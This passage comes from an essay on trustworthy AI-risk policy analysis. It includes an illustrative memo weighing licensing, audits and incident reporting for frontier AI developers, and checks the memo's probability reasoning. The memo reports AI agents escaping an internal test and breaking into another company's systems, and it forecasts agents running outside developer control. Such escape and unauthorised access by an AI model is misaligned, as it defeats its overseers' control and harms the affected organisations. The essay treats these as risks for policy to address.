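| **Corrections** | Untested | Yes, if they are right. Epoch AI fixed or removed 147 problems |
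| **Public scoring** | Untested | It exposes errors, but may not improve the next forecast |
| **Adversarial collaboration** | Untested | It clarified a disagreement without showing who was right |
| **Separating claims, fair accounts of rival options, editorial independence, recusal rules** | Untested | Untested |

More accurate work doesn't always earn more trust. An aide who hears that 42% of the problems in a benchmark had errors may trust Epoch AI less than an aide who has heard nothing, even though the benchmark is now better. Hearing about the errors also gives the aide a reason to wonder how many errors other benchmarks contain, since few organizations publish a list of theirs.

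### The licensing memo on one page

The analyst can fit most of these practices into the memo the aide asked for. Apart from the break-in and the 2023 study, the details below are invented.

> **Should Congress license frontier AI developers?**
>
> **Evidence.** In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control of them. I know of no case in which AI has caused mass death. Informed people disagree widely about the future. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics put it at 0.12%.
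>
> **My estimate.** I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills more than 10 million people by 2040, though I could defend anything from 3% to 20%. I multiplied a 50% chance that AI becomes capable of this, a 40% chance that such a system then attempts it or helps someone who does, and a 50% chance that we fail to stop it. All three figures are judgements. If yours are 20%, 5% and 10%, your answer is 0.1%.
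>
> **Licensing** would cost the government about $60 million a year, delay each new frontier model by four months and cut the risk by a tenth. Supporters say it is the only option here that can stop a dangerous model before anyone builds it. Opponents say it would protect large companies from smaller rivals.
>
> **Outside audits** would cost companies about $40 million a year, delay each model by one month and cut the risk by a twentieth. Supporters say audits find problems without letting officials decide who may build AI.
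>
> **Incident reporting** would cost about $5 million a year, cause no delay and cut the risk by a hundredth. Supporters say it would give Congress evidence it now lacks and would be easy to change later.
>
> I left out liability and the White House accord to save space, but can cover them if you wish.
>
> **What would change my mind.** I see a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI agent runs outside its developer's control for more than a week. My estimate will rise to 30% if that happens and fall to 5% if it doesn't. I would prefer audits to licensing if licensing delayed new models by more than a year.
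>
> **My preference.** I would choose licensing, with a law that expires after three years. That depends on my 10% estimate and on my view that lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a four-month delay. If I thought the risk was 0.1%, I would choose incident reporting.
>
> **Disclosure.** Coefficient Giving, which funds many groups worried about AI, provides half of my think tank's budget. I have never worked for an AI company or owned shares in one. My employer takes no position on licensing. A lawyer for small developers reviewed this memo and thinks my cost estimate for licensing is too low.

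The aide can check one part of this with a calculator. The estimates she expects to hold in 2028, weighted by how likely each is, should average out to the one she holds now:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

If she had written that her estimate would rise to 30% or stay at 10%, the weighted average would be 14%. She would then expect to become more worried, so she should already have raised her estimate. Passing this check suggests that she has thought about what evidence would count against her, though her 10% could still be wrong.

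The three numbers behind the estimate are weaker than they look, because she could have started with 10% and picked numbers that multiply to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics also tended to distrust arguments with several steps. But the aide can now say which number he rejects. If he thinks society would almost certainly stop such a system in time, they can discuss that, which is more productive than trading estimates of 10% and 0.1%.

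This memo may persuade fewer people than one that simply recommends licensing. An opponent could quote the lawyer's objection in a hearing, and a hurried aide may read only the paragraph on her preference. She can't prevent either, but that paragraph also includes the 10% figure and the option she would choose if she thought the risk was as low as the lawyer does.
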